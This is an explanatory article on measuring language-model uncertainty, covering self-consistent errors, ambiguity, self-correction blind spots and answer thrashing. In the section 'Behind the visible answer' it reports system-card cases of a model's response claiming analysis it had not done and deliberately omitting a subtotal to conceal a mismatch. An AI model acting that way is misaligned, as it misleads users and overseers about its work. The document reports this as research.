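A majority vote increases the error rate when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question incorrectly in 60% of attempts, the majority answer is wrong 75% of the time with 11 attempts and 98% of the time with 101.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are. They called an error self-consistent if the model's answer under greedy decoding was wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on a set of science questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Repeated sampling could therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' mistakes.

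Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy on two sets of questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, because self-consistent errors have the lowest possible entropy and a right answer can at best tie with them. If a fifth of the right answers show some disagreement, they rank below every wrong answer, and the other right answers tie with the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

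On hard questions, a large share of a model's most consistent answers can be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 attempts at each question. One of the two question sets was GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the GPQA results, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of results and was wrong in 36% of those, although the two models had similar accuracy overall.

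The participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question. Ding notes that a few of these questions look ambiguous or have a doubtful answer key, so not every case is the model's error.

GPT-4.1 is an old model by late 2026, and it wasn't asked to reason step by step. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to do so lowered its error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. But newer Claude models, which reason internally, still made such errors in a small check where Ding drew ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

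Nobody has established why a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, as some models did in all ten attempts at the car wash question. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later supervised training. Ding suggests training on human preferences, which can concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Neither study tested these explanations.

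### What a second model adds

A different model may not have learned the same falsehood. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats when asked the same question again. The detector feeds the first model's answer to the second model and uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the answer is right. On the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 7B in science, a probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding Llama 3.1 70B as the second model raised it to 0.88, and adding a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.85.

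Ding's results look much less encouraging. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 GPQA questions, and on 10 of those 15 they chose the same wrong option. Given the letters each model tends to choose when it is wrong, chance would produce about five matches. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 10 of 14. With Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could be chance.

The two findings are compatible because they cover different sets of questions. Tan and colleagues count every question on which one model is consistently wrong, including those the other model gets right. Ding counts only questions that both models get wrong, and each question has just three wrong options. A second model can therefore catch many errors, but when it is also wrong, it often gives the same wrong answer.

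Larger comparisons show the same pattern. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or have characteristics in common. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

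Choosing a model from another family reduces this overlap less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for two models that judge the same statements true or false. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

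$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false statements. If their errors were independent, they would both accept the same 4%. With a correlation of 0.36 the figure is 9.8%, and with 0.26 it is 8.2%. Replacing one model with another that accepts 15% of false statements, with the correlation still at 0.36, gives 8.1%. In this example, lowering one model's acceptance rate by five percentage points reduces shared errors about as much as lowering the correlation by 0.10.

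Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, using probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

They also describe a check that needs no answer key. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. Across their tests, both models contradicted themselves in this way on between 30% and 78% of the errors they shared in their text answers. The check can't detect the error when a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those two verdicts are consistent.

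Adding many more models does not remove the failures they share. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. When models had to answer GPQA questions without seeing the answer options, all of them failed on 12.7%. A vote among the models can't produce the right answer on these questions because none of them gave it.

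Comparing models in pairs is not enough to predict this rate. If three models are each wrong on half the questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter, all three could fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none. In the first case, exactly one model fails on each remaining question. In the second, all three succeed on a quarter of the questions and exactly two fail on each of the rest. On the mathematics problems, statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a rate of about 2%, less than half of what Chen observed. Seventeen problems are a small sample, though, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

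### Different answers without missing knowledge

"Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers. If a model knows both and gives each one half the time, the entropy of its answers is ln 2, or about 0.69. That is not far below the 0.80 for the ten Canberra replies, three of which were wrong.

An ambiguous question can have a similar effect. If a user asks when "that building" went up without saying which one, the model's answers may give different years because they refer to different buildings. The answers may also all refer to the same building and so agree, even though the question is unclear.

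A higher temperature also creates disagreement. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 at temperature 1 and gives the remaining 0.02 to a single wrong answer. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten attempts from 18% to 74%.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared these causes under controlled conditions. They built 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one missing a detail needed to answer it. One example in their instructions is which club was first to win the European Cup, Cup Winners' Cup and UEFA Cup. The ambiguous version replaces the names with "all three of those tournaments". People checked the questions and often edited them. They tested 20 uncertainty scores on three open models.

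For an ambiguous question, a response counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The table shows how well two of the scores rank poor responses last, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives when asked whether its answer is correct. The last column mixes ambiguous questions with clear ones.

| Model | Score | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and ambiguous |
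|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Stated confidence | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Ambiguity weakened semantic entropy in all three models. Stated confidence weakened less, and it outperformed semantic entropy in the two larger models. Goloburda and colleagues also argue that any score based on disagreement is unreliable when a question has several valid answers. The argument is sound, but the effect is clear only for Gemma in this table. The other two models may often have given the same valid answer on every attempt.

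The three models asked for clarification on between 0% and 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. The prompt told them to reply in one sentence and provide only the answer, and following those instructions left little room to ask anything. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that the models failed to notice the ambiguity.

Ambiguity often increases the spread of a model's answers. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, found that entropy computed from token probabilities tended to be higher on truly ambiguous items. But a gap in knowledge can raise entropy too. The causes also overlap, since an ambiguous prompt can itself make randomly sampled answers more varied, as *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* points out.

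The content of the replies may be more informative than how much they differ. If the replies give different years for different buildings, the question is probably ambiguous. If they give different years for the same building, missing knowledge is more likely. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) automated this diagnosis by giving several responses from one model to a second model, which judged whether the disagreement came from ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. The second model also named any missing facts.

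Nan and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions, one built around ambiguity, and concluded that it could help people choose a remedy. The remedy would be a request for clarification if the question is ambiguous, or a search or a supplied fact if the model lacks knowledge. The method relies on disagreement among the model's answers, so it can't diagnose an error that the model repeats consistently.

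### One wording and the whole question

Repeated attempts usually reuse the same prompt, so they measure the distribution of answers to that wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" 90% of the time with one wording and 40% of the time with another. Ten attempts with the first wording would suggest that the model is nearly certain, while ten with the second would suggest that it is mostly wrong.

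The variance of the answers has two parts, one within each wording and one between wordings. Counting "Canberra" as 1 and anything else as 0, the variances within the two wordings are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which average 0.165. The variance between their means is 0.0625. The total is 0.2275, so 27% of the variation comes from the wording, and repeating a single wording would never reveal it.

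Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, used a similar calculation on the embeddings of whole answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer 1,000 questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and varied how they spread the attempts over paraphrases. These are the AUROCs for the total variance:

| Attempts | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 at one wording | 0.79 | 0.67 |
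| 1 at each of 6 wordings | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 12 at one wording | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 3 at each of 4 wordings | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Six answers to different wordings of a question predicted errors at least as well as twelve answers to the same wording. Paraphrasing and raising the temperature both improved the AUROC, but only raising the temperature made the answers less accurate.

The benefit of varying the wording depended on how the model had been trained. With twelve attempts on TriviaQA, using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 for the chat version of Llama 2, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version, which had no chat training. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are several generations old, so the effect could be quite different in size in current models.

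In multiple-choice tests, a model's answer can depend on the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions twice and drew 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across the orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models also chose option D less often than the others, whatever it contained. When all 50 answers are the same letter, the agreement can therefore reflect a bias toward a position as well as knowledge of the answer.

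Different models can also expose ambiguity that one model hides. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, wanted to detect requests that need a clarifying question. Their method gets one answer from each of five models, groups the answers by meaning and flags the request if the entropy is at least 0.45. A single dissenting model gives an entropy of 0.50, so any disagreement is enough. They compared the share of requests flagged this way with the share flagged by sampling one model repeatedly:

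| Test set | Requests that needed clarification | Flagged with one model | Flagged with five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 62% | 54% | 78% |
| IN3 | 88% | 34% | 73% |
| CLAMBER | 50% | 31% | 61% |

The single model flagged too few requests on all three sets, and on IN3 it missed well over half of those that needed clarification. Yang and colleagues explain that one model can keep choosing the same interpretation, even at a higher temperature. The five models flagged too many requests on the other two sets, and on ClariLM-test their total was further from the correct number than the single model's. Models can also disagree because one of them lacks a fact, so their disagreement doesn't measure only ambiguity. These totals don't show whether either method flagged the right requests.

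### What "real uncertainty" could mean

A model's "uncertainty" could mean the spread of its answers, its internal state or the doubt it expresses. According to *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024), some researchers apply "confidence" to a particular answer and "uncertainty" to the question as a whole, while others treat the two as the same thing.

The spread of answers is the easiest of the three to measure, but it depends on the temperature and the wording. A model's internal activations can contain information that the spread doesn't show. Tan and colleagues' probes, trained on a different set of questions, had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.79 on self-consistent errors, where the sampled answers all agreed. The activations therefore carry some sign of the error, but the researchers needed an answer key to train the probes, so this result doesn't show that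 the model uses that sign.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that developers should train models for faithful uncertainty, which means that the doubt users see in a response matches the model's tendency to give conflicting answers. They favor this over withholding doubtful answers, which also removes many correct ones. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. A model that expressed its doubt could still give those answers, with a suitable warning.

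To measure faithfulness, they first ask the same question $k$ times. If $c$ of the sampled answers contradict an answer $A$, the model's confidence in $A$ is the share that do not:

$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = \frac{k - c}{k}$$

This rule treats "Queens" and "New York City" as compatible birthplaces, so it avoids the grouping problem with semantic entropy. A grading model then estimates decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to the answer being correct, judging only by its wording. For a response with one claim, faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence.

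If a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Canberra" in seven of ten attempts, a flat "It's Canberra" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.7. "It's probably Canberra", with a decisiveness of 0.7, has a faithfulness of 1. But a flat "It's Sydney" also scores 1 if the model answers "Sydney" every time. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge can fix them. They describe faithfulness as a match with the model's internal state, but their formula measures the spread of its answers.

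They report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 when faithfulness is averaged evenly over all levels of confidence. They take 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, and conclude that expressed doubt only weakly tracks disagreement. Even that conclusion may be too generous, because 0.5 is the score of a model that always sounds certain, and a model that always sounds half-sure would score 0.75 without tracking anything. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that a model's wording follows its confidence.

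This is compatible with Del and colleagues' finding that stated confidence helps to predict errors. They asked for a number and compared it with the answer key, while Yona and colleagues compared the wording of a response with other attempts. A model can hedge poorly in ordinary prose and still give a useful number when asked for one.

The result of each of these measures has several possible explanations, and further tests can narrow them down. Without an answer key, the first two cases in this table look the same, and so do the last two.

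| Case | What it supports | What could explain it | Test that separates the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts agree and are right | The model gives this answer dependably in this set-up | Knowledge of the fact, or a habit that happens to fit, such as favouring one option | Reword the question, reorder the options and ask the reverse question. Knowledge should survive all three. |
| Attempts agree and are wrong | The error is not an unlucky draw | A learned falsehood, outdated information, one fixed reading of an ambiguous question, or a faulty answer key | Check the key against an outside source, then state the date and the intended meaning. An error that remains points to a learned falsehood, and a more accurate model may expose it. |
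| Attempts disagree and the most common answer is right | The model can produce the right answer, but a single attempt may miss it | Partial knowledge, several valid answers, or a high temperature | Check whether the other answers are also valid, then repeat at a lower temperature. |
| Attempts disagree and the most common answer is wrong | The model does not dependably reach the right answer in this set-up | Missing knowledge, ambiguity, or slips in reasoning | Add the missing detail to the question, then separately supply the relevant fact. If the first removes the disagreement, the cause was ambiguity. If only the second does, it was missing knowledge. If neither does, suspect the reasoning. |

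## How a wrong answer and its correction come about in one response

When a response opens with one answer and closes with another, the model generated the second with the first already in its input, so the two aren't independent samples. It therefore matters a lot whether the model answers before or after it reasons, and an ordinary instruction such as "answer yes or no, then explain" makes it answer first.

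### Answering before reasoning

Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the answer and $r$ the reasoning. A model that answers first produces the pair with probability

$$p(a \mid q)\; p(r \mid q, a)$$

and a model that reasons first produces it with probability

$$p(r \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, r)$$

In the first formula, the model writes its explanation after the answer, so even an excellent explanation cannot affect which answer it chose. The computation the model does before its first word is enough for an easy question. But a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute for any one token. Written reasoning gets around this limit because each new token brings another pass through the layers, and later tokens can use the results of earlier computation.

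Once a model has written an answer, it can stop, defend the answer or contradict it. The car wash puzzle, for example, asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. If a model that reasons before answering mentions this fact in 80% of attempts, and recommends driving in all of those attempts and no others, it is right 80% of the time.

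Now suppose the model's instructions make it open with "Walk" every time. If 80% of the explanations still mention the decisive fact, and half of those go on to reverse the answer, then 40% of responses end on "Drive". Another 40% mention the fact but keep "Walk" as the answer, and the last 20% never mention it. The model has the same knowledge in both set-ups, but its accuracy has halved. The real loss could be larger, because explanations usually support the answer they follow, so opening with "Walk" probably makes the model less likely to mention the fact.

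Zhang and colleagues described this pattern in 2023 and called it "hallucination snowballing". A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up. According to the summary of their finding in *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the tokens that follow a hallucination often agree with it, which suggested a built-in limit on correction during generation. The limit can't be strict, since the ChatGPT reply about 2027 opened with "No" and still ended on the right answer.

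### "Short answer: Walk"

The most detailed published example of a reversal also involves the car wash puzzle. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, started from a fault in InterviewMate, a product that coaches people through job interviews. Its system prompt told the model to use STAR, a method that covers the situation, task, action and result in that order. In an earlier study, a short prompt built around STAR had raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 17 correct answers out of 20 on the puzzle, but InterviewMate still gave the wrong answer, "Walk".

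Jo then ran three conditions on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 trials each at a temperature of 0.7. Two used the product's prompt of more than 60 lines, each with a different profile of the job candidate the model was meant to play. The third used only the original ten-line STAR prompt. Setting the temperature switched off the model's thinking mode, so any written reasoning had to appear in the response itself.

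| System prompt | Recommended driving | Stated that the car must be there | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product prompt, first profile | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Product prompt, second profile | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| STAR prompt alone | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

A check with 100 trials of the STAR prompt alone gave 100 correct answers, and all 100 stated the constraint.

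Jo argues that the product prompt makes the model conclude first and reason afterwards. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Jo blames the instruction "Lead with specifics", but it continues "not generalities", so it calls for concrete detail, not an early verdict. Jo also blames an instruction to put the "Point first", but those words don't appear in the prompt printed in the paper's appendix. That prompt does limit answers to 30 to 60 words, which leaves very little room for four steps of reasoning, and it surrounds STAR with rules about quoting exact figures. The two product conditions differed only in the candidate's profile, yet they scored 0 and 6 out of 20, a gap that chance would produce about 2% of the time. So something besides the order of the instructions affects the result. A much better test would keep the long prompt and change only whether the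 model reasons or answers first.

In the middle row of the table, 2 of the 7 responses that stated the decisive constraint passed as recommendations to drive (29%), compared with 4 of the 13 that didn't state it (31%). Stating the constraint made no visible difference to the recommendation. With the STAR prompt alone, responses recommended driving whenever they stated the constraint, and only then.

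We would expect this if the model had picked its verdict before writing the reasoning. But the counts are tiny, and a program scored the responses by looking for set phrases. Phrase matching is bad at scoring responses that contain both "walk" and "drive", so some of the five apparent failures may have been reversals.

The response that opens "Short answer: Walk" came from a single manual test, not from one of these trials. Jo ran the test with a separate profile that had the short STAR prompt as a custom instruction. The response gives the distance as 50 metres, where the trials used 100. The four STAR steps follow the opening. The action is to walk over first "to confirm" and then drive the car there, and the result is that the user wastes no fuel. The response then explains that the user has to drive, because the car is what needs washing, and it ends with advice to drive.

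Jo calls the STAR breakdown "post-hoc rationalization", meaning reasoning written to justify a conclusion already reached. But Jo also writes that STAR worked, and that the model identified the constraint and corrected itself. These descriptions can't all be true of the whole text, since a rationalization of "Walk" should end by recommending a walk.

The middle of the response fits Jo's reading. Walking to a car wash to confirm something, then walking home to fetch the car, makes sense only as a way of keeping "Walk" in the answer. Saving fuel is also a reason to walk, not to drive. The last two lines don't fit, because they state the fact that refutes the opening answer and then reverse that answer. The first answer seems to have influenced the reasoning for a few lines without determining the conclusion. "Commitment" fairly describes what a user sees on screen, where "Walk" appears first,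 but it overstates how much the first answer limits what the model can write next.

The response can't show why the ending changed either. The model may have written "drive" because it had just stated the constraint, or it may tend to end that way whatever comes before. To find out, someone could keep the text before the sentence about the constraint the same, generate the ending many times with that sentence and many times without it, and compare the results. Whether the response counts as correct depends on the scoring rule.

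Reasoning before answering doesn't fully protect a model against rationalization. Jo cites 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which cues in the prompt pushed models towards wrong answers, lowering accuracy by up to 36%. The models' step-by-step explanations were plausible but never mentioned the cues.

### Errors planted in the response

One response can't show how often models correct themselves, and waiting for a model to make enough natural mistakes is slow. Tsui instead wrote an error into the beginning of the model's own response and let the model continue. For comparison, he put the identical error in the user's message and let the model reply, keeping everything else the same.

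In the simplest example, the user asked for the sum of 1 and 1. When "The answer is 3" was planted in the model's response, the model stopped there without correcting it. It had the knowledge to do so, because it objected and gave the answer as 2 when the same sentence was in the user's message.

Tsui used three sets of problems:

- 286 trivial tasks with small errors in the answer, such as a number off by one
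- 1,313 school mathematics problems, with reasoning errors that GPT-4.1 inserted and a second model checked
- 448 harder mathematics problems with real errors from model-written solutions

He tested 14 open models that don't reason before answering, at temperature zero, and compared how often each reached the right final answer in the two conditions:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own response}}{\text{accuracy after the same error from the user}}$$

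A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 20/60, or 67%. The average over the 14 models was 64.5%. Logic and object-tracking problems gave a similar 62.8%. Two commercial models had somewhat smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The blind spot measure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model corrects errors. A model that corrects 2% of its own errors and 4% of the user's would have a blind spot of 50%, as would one that corrects 40% and 80%. The two conditions also differ in where the error appears. An error in the user's message comes before a new response, where assessing what the user wrote is the obvious thing to do, while an error in the model's response may come at a point where the response looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of whose message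 contains the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Some of the blind spot may therefore be a tendency to stop after giving an answer.

### What "Wait" changes

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the planted error. The word gives no information about the right answer, but adding it cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would bring a blind spot of 64.5% down to about 7%. The next table shows how often six of the models reached the right answer after an error in their own response, averaged over the three sets of problems. The last column gives the result for a version of the same model, or a related model, that reasons before answering.

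| Model | No cue | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3 14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 10% | 86% | 85% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 33% | 86% | 88% |

The models could evidently correct most of these errors but usually didn't begin to on their own. "Wait" helps in two ways: it keeps the response from ending, and it suggests that something is wrong. "But" and "However" also keep a response going but helped less, so the suggestion of an error probably accounts for part of the gain. Every problem in these sets contains an error, so a model that reversed its answer whenever "Wait" appeared would do well here but would replace correct answers with wrong ones elsewhere. These results alone therefore can't show that the cue raises accuracy in ordinary use.

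Tsui attributes the blind spot to chat models' training examples. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "however" and "hold on". In five common chat datasets, the median example contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. People who write or choose example answers for chat models tend to prefer answers without mistakes, so few training examples show an error followed by a correction.

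He tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning texts that included corrections. Its blind spot on mathematics problems fell by 76%, although over 98% of the texts were not about mathematics. The model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting rather than more arithmetic. But the habit doesn't work equally well on all tasks. A version of the same Llama model that DeepSeek trained on 600,000 reasoning texts had a blind spot of only 0.5% on the harder mathematics but 49% on the trivial tasks.

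In another experiment, Tsui took two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and computed the average difference between their internal activations when an error was their own and when it was the user's. Subtracting that difference while a model processed its own error made it correct the error more often, whereas shifting the activations in a random direction mostly had little effect. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations along that difference, yet it greatly increased correction in both models. There are apparently at least two separate ways to trigger a correction, and Tsui has identified the internal basis of only one.

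### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are often ones that the model would never have made, like 1 + 1 = 3, so it can be expected to spot them in a user's message. The 64.5% figure is therefore not the share of their own errors that models could fix but don't. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, or because they had it and again failed to use it. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch.

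There is good evidence of a blind spot for natural errors, but no good estimate of its size, and later work has done little to provide one. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) starts from Tsui's 64.5% and investigates why generating a token would make a model less able to detect an error in it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) moves the review of a model's work to a fresh session, on the hypothesis that the model will then treat the work as someone else's, but it doesn't measure the blind spot directly.

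In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. Performance hardly improved, even on simple tasks, and the models handled their own errors much worse than the planted ones, which is another reason for caution. This doesn't contradict Tsui's training result, because he trained on reasoning texts from other models and tested on planted errors, while Wu and colleagues trained on planted errors and tested on the models' own.

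Wu and colleagues also found that models often repeated a mistake straight after identifying it. A model can therefore detect that an answer is wrong without producing a different one.

### Behind the visible answer

Reasoning models had a small blind spot in Tsui's tests, and sometimes a negative one, meaning they recovered from their own errors more often than from the user's. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter reasoning version of Llama recovered from 66% of its own errors on the harder mathematics and 63% of the user's. Such a model can make and correct an error entirely in its hidden reasoning, whereas Jo's response shows both steps in the visible text.

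The visible answer usually follows from the hidden reasoning, but not always. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, includes several exceptions. In one training example, the model had to score how likely some code was to compile. Its reasoning repeatedly settled on 0.85, but its response gave 0.82 without comment. In another, the model guessed the answer to a cube-folding puzzle because the puzzle looked familiar. Its response stated that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, though it had not done that analysis.

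A third example is closer to a concealed contradiction. The model was answering a multiple-choice accounting question and calculated 3,300, which wasn't an option. It picked an option of about 3,600. The model wrote in its reasoning that showing one of the subtotals would expose the mismatch, so it left the subtotal out. Anthropic found answers this misleading, or worse, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. It gives no rate for the milder cases in training, but calls their number surprising.

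So a visible reversal at least shows the user that there is a conflict, while a smooth response occasionally conceals one.

### Answer thrashing

In a few cases, a model's reasoning reaches the right answer and rejects the wrong one, but the model keeps writing the wrong one. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing", and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an example from training in which the model had to find the area of a triangle. The model derived −½*S* = −12 and correctly calculated *S* = 24, then gave the final answer as 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", announced 24, and wrote 48 again. After several more rounds, it blamed a demon. The response that followed this reasoning derived *S* = 24 in one line and gave the area as 48 in the next.

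Anthropic often saw a wrong answer and its correction in the same response on problems where the training data had the wrong answer. During reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for responses that match an answer key. For one problem, the key contained 48 although the correct answer was 24, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. When the model then worked the problem out, its calculation led to 24, but it had a habit of writing 48.

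Evidence from inside the model supports this account. Anthropic's researchers traced the "48" to an internal feature that promotes that output and was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which translates activations into words, described the model as recognising a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Both results concern a single transcript, but they agree with each other and with the faulty answer key.

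In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported thrashing on variable names in code as well as on numerical answers, and it now suspects a broader cause, memorised sequences in general. The model usually recovered and gave the right output in its visible response. Occasionally it gave up and returned something empty, such as a list with no items.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, and about 70% less often in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was roughly 0.03%. The 0.5% figure in the Opus 4.6 card is the share of training episodes in which a feature associated with panic was active. Many of those episodes contained no thrashing, so 0.5% is not the rate of thrashing.

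Anthropic didn't expect to see much of this behaviour outside training, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports something similar in deployed copies of Mythos 5. The cause was an early prototype of a safeguard that altered the model's abilities at runtime and led to repeated failures of reasoning. The version that Anthropic launched did not increase the signs of distress it was tracking, and Anthropic has since replaced that version. The episode suggests that outside interference with a model's computation can produce much the same behaviour as memorisation can.

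### Why thrashing is neither doubt nor correction

Most transcripts full of reversals probably do reflect extreme uncertainty. Anthropic's newer system cards count responses in which the model settles on an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times. During the later stages of training, this share never exceeded 4% for Claude Opus 5, but it passed 10% early on for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the lowest rate of the models it compares. Even a rate of 1% would be a hundred times the estimate for thrashing, but these figures don't update that estimate because they count changes of mind whatever the cause.

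The card for Opus 5 includes an example in which the model found two defensible readings of a probability problem, one giving 1/3 and the other 2/5, and changed its mind 30 times before settling on an answer. At one point it put the odds at 50-50. This is an extreme case of ordinary uncertainty, since each answer had an argument behind it. A clearer statement of the problem would probably have resolved it.

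In the triangle problem, the working supported only 24. More information about the triangle would not have helped, because the model had already worked out the answer and justified it. Repeated sampling could easily fail to distinguish this kind of error from indecision, since an even split between 24 and 48 would have the same entropy as an even split between 1/3 and 2/5. Someone would have to read the reasoning to find that one model was undecided between 1/3 and 2/5, while the other had worked out 24 but sometimes wrote 48.

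Thrashing fails as self-correction, although it contains more apparent corrections than almost any other kind of response. Tsui divides self-correction into knowing the right answer, treating one's own text as open to correction, and starting to re-examine it. In the triangle transcript, the model does all three several times, but its final answer is still wrong. A correction also has to change the answer the model writes, and a memorised sequence can prevent this. Counting how often a model writes "wait" or "no" would therefore rank this response among the best at self-correction. An automatic grader with the same faulty key would also mark its final answer of 48 as correct.

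## Testing whether a correction is reasoning or a lucky second draw

Models often get a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next, so a wrong answer can be corrected without any reasoning. To tell whether a correction is more than luck, we need to know how often a plain second attempt would also have been right.

### What chance alone repairs

If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and its second answer doesn't depend on its first, it goes from wrong to right with probability (1 − *p*) × *p* and from right to wrong with probability *p* × (1 − *p*). These are equal, so on average second answers are exactly as accurate as first ones. This holds for each question, and therefore for any set of questions.

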